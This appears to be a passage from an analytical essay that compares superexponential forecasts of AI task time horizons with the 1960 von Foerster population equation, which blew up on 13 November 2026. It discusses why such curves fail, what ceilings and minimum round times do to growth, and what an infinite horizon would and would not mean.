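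| Unlimited growth in intelligence | Apparently nobody | Every measure of capability rises without limit, and so does the speed of research |

titotal put the AI 2027 inputs into the formula for 2030 and got a time horizon of −2542 − 11372i hours. But titotal, who mainly wanted better evidence for the curve, didn't reject it for that alone.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and expects progress to continue after that. A later milestone in its model is a superintelligence whose lead over the best people in nearly every kind of mental work is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

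As for unlimited growth, Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes a modelled quantity will really become infinite.

### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

The date of one such forecast has now arrived. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation in *Science* in which the world's population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

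Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. The three engineers suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might provide for itself better. They let the growth rate rise as a power of the population N:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola:

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that K was 179 billion, k was 0.99 and the blow-up date t0 was 2026.87. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for rough estimates spanning two thousand years.

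This is the same growth law as the AI 2027 curve for time horizons, but with an exponent of about 2.01 instead of 1.15. Each doubling of the population therefore takes about half as long as the one before, whereas each doubling of the time horizon takes 90% as long.

The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the calculated date had an error of five and a half years either way, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster also didn't expect an infinite population. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, the 1960 paper suggested that society would develop some mechanism to keep the population within bounds.

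Demographers were unimpressed. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reposts an account from *Science* of how the public health expert Harold Dorn replied two years later. Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable. They took decades to do so:

| Date | 1960 equation | Exponential | Actual population |
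|---|---|---|---|
| November 1960 | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| November 1993 | 5.6 billion | 4.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 billion | 5.1 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 billion | 6.9 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion |

The exponential starts from the equation's population in November 1960 and grows at the equation's rate for that month, 1.5% a year. The actual populations are United Nations estimates. For the last one, I used the figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), 8.301 billion on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% a year, which give about 8.33 billion on 13 November. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a slightly lower 8.2 billion for July.

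Halfway to its blow-up date, the equation was almost exactly right, while the exponential forecast was a billion people too low. Someone who rejected the equation in 1960 because it led to infinity, and used the exponential instead, would have had a worse forecast for the next forty years. By the end, the exponential was within 9% of the actual population.

The error of five and a half years in the blow-up date doesn't account for the equation's failure. With a date of 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the equation would still give a population of about 33 billion in November 2026.

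### When and why population left the curve

Researchers disagree about when the departure from the curve began. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates it to the 1960s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* reports a growing gap from the late 1970s, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000. All three can be roughly right, because the growth rate departed from the curve long before the population size did.

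In the 1960 equation, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite. That gives 1.6% for 1963. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the actual rate peaked that year at over 2%. The equation gives 2% for 1977 and 15.5% for mid-2020, when the actual rate had fallen below 1%.

The population had grown faster than the equation required, and it did not lose this lead until the 1990s. In 1987 Umpleby published an update in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994. About thirty years passed between the peak in the growth rate and a visible shortfall in the number of people. Forecasters who want an early sign that time horizons are departing from a superexponential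 curve should likewise watch the doubling time rather than the horizon.

Refitting the curve can also hide the population's departure from it. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clear deviation from the hyperbola and drew one that became infinite around 2040. The original equation gave 11.2 billion people for 2010, when there were 7 billion, so the fit depended heavily on moving the date at which the curve became infinite.

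Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population data for 1700 to 2000 with a curve that becomes infinite in 2030. This is close to the date von Foerster and his colleagues originally calculated, but the fit is loose near its end, since its constants imply 8.5 billion people in 2000. Yakovenko also found that the population before 1700 followed a slower curve, which becomes infinite in 3130. Von Foerster's group had calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted their date to within 110 years, but on Yakovenko's reconstruction, the data up to her time pointed to a date more than a thousand years later.

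According to Cohen, population left the curve because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility the equation left out, and not because food or land ran out. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, calls the failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances.

Critics at the time pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. The equation first gives a doubling time shorter than that in May 2025, at a population of about 120 billion, so the curve had to fail by then. It failed some thirty years earlier, for an unrelated reason, when fewer than 7 billion people were alive. A physical limit of this kind gives the latest date at which a curve can fail, and it would be a mistake to expect the curve to hold until then.

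*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* notes that a similar fit to economic data for the years 1 to 1973 would have made world GDP infinite on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

### A model can be right for a while

Ord argues that models of this kind may be useful over a limited range. Many exponentials turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, but they are still useful while they last. A hyperbola could likewise describe part of an intelligence explosion better than an equally simple curve, and perhaps explain why progress was so fast, even if progress later stopped following it.

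A superexponential curve might be accurate for only a short time and still describe an enormous rise in capability. If time horizons followed the AI 2027 curve for 40 months and then left it, five months before the curve becomes infinite, the 80% horizon would have grown from 15 minutes to about 240 work-years. An exponential with the same first doubling time would have reached only 118 hours, or about three working weeks. A forecaster who used the superexponential curve would have correctly predicted a nearly two-millionfold increase, which matters far more than being wrong about the last five months.

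However, this defence depends on how long horizons follow the curve. If they leave it after 20 months, the curve will have predicted 12 hours by then and the exponential 5.4, so choosing the right curve will have made little difference. The curve itself doesn't show when horizons will leave it.

The population equation is a discouraging precedent. It describes almost five doublings between the time of Christ and 1958, but it held for only about one more doubling after it was published.

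A model that becomes infinite at a finite time can also be wrong because it grows too slowly. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola by simplifying an equation in which each person's productivity rises as e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is the strength of the feedback. The simplification replaces e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, which is accurate only while Ky is small. As the simplified model approaches infinity, Ky becomes large and 1 + Ky falls far below e^(Ky), so the model grows more slowly than the original equation.

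The simplified equation replaces e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, which is smaller, so the full equation reaches infinity sooner. If Ky starts at 0.1, the simplified version reaches infinity after 2.40 times the basic growth time, and the full version after 1.82 times. The fact that an approximation breaks down near the blow-up date therefore isn't enough to conclude that growth will slow.

### Ceilings on capability

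Ord expects two kinds of limit to stop the growth. The better known is a ceiling on capability. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favored its opponent, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

AI might level off well below that. Ord mentions the energy and matter available in one solar system, the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, and gaps in the training data, such as knowledge that is hard to put into words. An AI system could also become so large or complicated that further improvement stalls before it is close to optimal in any respect.

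How much a ceiling matters for the date depends on how high it is. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its square, which makes it infinite after 100 months. A damping term can impose a ceiling C:

dA/dt = (A² − A³/C) / 100

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 months | 10 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 99 months | 100 | 70 | 4.6 |
| 100 months | infinite | 185 | 4.8 |

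With the high ceiling, capability passes 980 by month 101. It never becomes infinite, but the predicted date of infinity is an excellent forecast of when capability will rise rapidly to its limit. With the low ceiling, that date is nearly useless because growth has been slowing for most of the period.

### A minimum time for each round

The other limit is a minimum generation time, which Ord considers particularly likely. His theorem rules out a blow-up if every round of AI improvement takes at least some fixed time. Growth then becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount of capability, or exponential if each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor.

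Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and sketches how it might unfold. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off near its ceiling.

For example, suppose that each round doubles capability, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10% less time until they reach a minimum of three months. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite after ten years. With it, the rounds stop shortening after almost eight years, when capability is about 16,000 times its starting level. At ten years, capability is about 8 million times its starting level, and it keeps doubling every three months until it gets near the ceiling.

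A forecaster who fitted a superexponential curve during the first seven years would have correctly predicted the acceleration but not how it ended. In real data, the acceleration would probably fade before it stopped, so the end would be less abrupt.

World population went through some of these phases. Yakovenko describes exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, superexponential growth until 1700 and then an even faster hyperbola. No long period of fast exponential growth followed. Instead, the growth rate peaked in 1963 and started to fall. AI progress could also skip that phase if a ceiling or a shortage of some input starts to slow it while rounds are still getting shorter.

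Progress that stays finite could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Reading the curve before and after its blow-up date

A forecaster can use the part of the curve before the blow-up date to estimate when the horizon will pass a particular finite length, if there is some reason to think the curve holds that far. The forecaster can also check the curve against new results, since on the AI 2027 curve each doubling should take a tenth of the time left before the blow-up date.

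If the quantity can't be infinite in reality, the forecaster can look for an effect missing from the model that would become important before the blow-up date. Ord compares this to physics, where an infinity in a model often shows that there must be such an effect. In 1960, it would have been better to ask what might change birth rates before 2026 than how many people could fit on the Earth.

The formula has no meaning after the date when its value becomes infinite. If we round k to 1, the population equation gives minus 179 billion people for November 2027. With k at 0.99, the result is a complex number, as is titotal's horizon for 2030.

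It is tempting to replace the infinity with something more reasonable at the same date. Yakovenko does this by adding a constant to the formula that keeps it finite:

N = C / √((t0 − t)² + w²)

With w = 32 years, the modelled population peaks at about 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. This peak comes from the choice of formula, and it already looks wrong because the Statistics Times estimate was above 8.23 billion by July 2026. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses are slightly lower, but at the current growth rate they will have passed that level too. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to keep growing to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

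Even a correct prediction that the hyperbola would fail around now didn't determine whether population would peak, level off or keep growing more slowly. Forecasting what AI will be like after the date when a model's time horizon becomes infinite likewise requires a separate model for that period, with its own evidence.

### Why an infinite horizon wouldn't mean infinite intelligence

Unlike a population, a time horizon can become infinite without anything physical becoming infinite, for instance when an agent reaches full reliability on the tasks in question. A forecast that the time horizon will become infinite by a finite date could therefore come true.

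According to Ord, an infinity in one measure implies an infinity in another if the second must grow without limit whenever the first does. Chess ratings, for example, are a logarithm of playing strength, which determines the odds of winning, so infinite strength would mean an infinite rating. But a success rate can't exceed 100%, however long the time horizon gets. Ord concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite.

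An agent with an infinite horizon might still lack abilities that the tasks don't test. Ord names continual learning (picking up new knowledge and skills after training), learning from few examples, and creativity. Kokotajlo likewise wrote in December 2025 that continual learning and data efficiency were the two most plausible limitations of current methods.

An agent that succeeds at real ten-year projects must probably be able to learn, since nobody completes such a project without learning along the way. But a ten-year horizon is much weaker evidence of that ability if it comes from extending a curve fitted to short, well-specified computer tasks, where an agent may get by with what it learned in training and some notes.

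An infinite time horizon does not measure an agent's efficiency. Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. An agent that needs a thousand times as much data or computing power as another could have the same infinite horizon but, on Chollet's view, be far less intelligent.

Problems that no person can solve would remain as well. Suppose two agents can both complete every task that people can, and one can also solve some of these harder problems. On the human-relative reading, both have infinite horizons, because a problem that no person can solve has no length. The measure would stop distinguishing between AI systems at a point when their differences might matter most.

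Even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that is good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord thinks performance could level off on tasks without such a check, however much computing power developers have.

Finally, a time horizon measures the length of tasks, and Ord doubts that an infinite horizon would make each round of AI research much shorter. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each new model, with two months for design and coding, three for training and one for testing. If an agent with an infinite horizon took over the design and coding but worked at human speed, the round would still take six months. If the agent did that part instantly, the round would take four months, but the gain would come from the agent's speed.

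Longer horizons can also reduce the supervision agents need, which lets a company run more of them at once and may well speed up the research. But in this example no piece of work lasts longer than three months. Once agents can reliably handle three-month tasks, extending their horizon to a century or to infinity wouldn't make the next model arrive any sooner.
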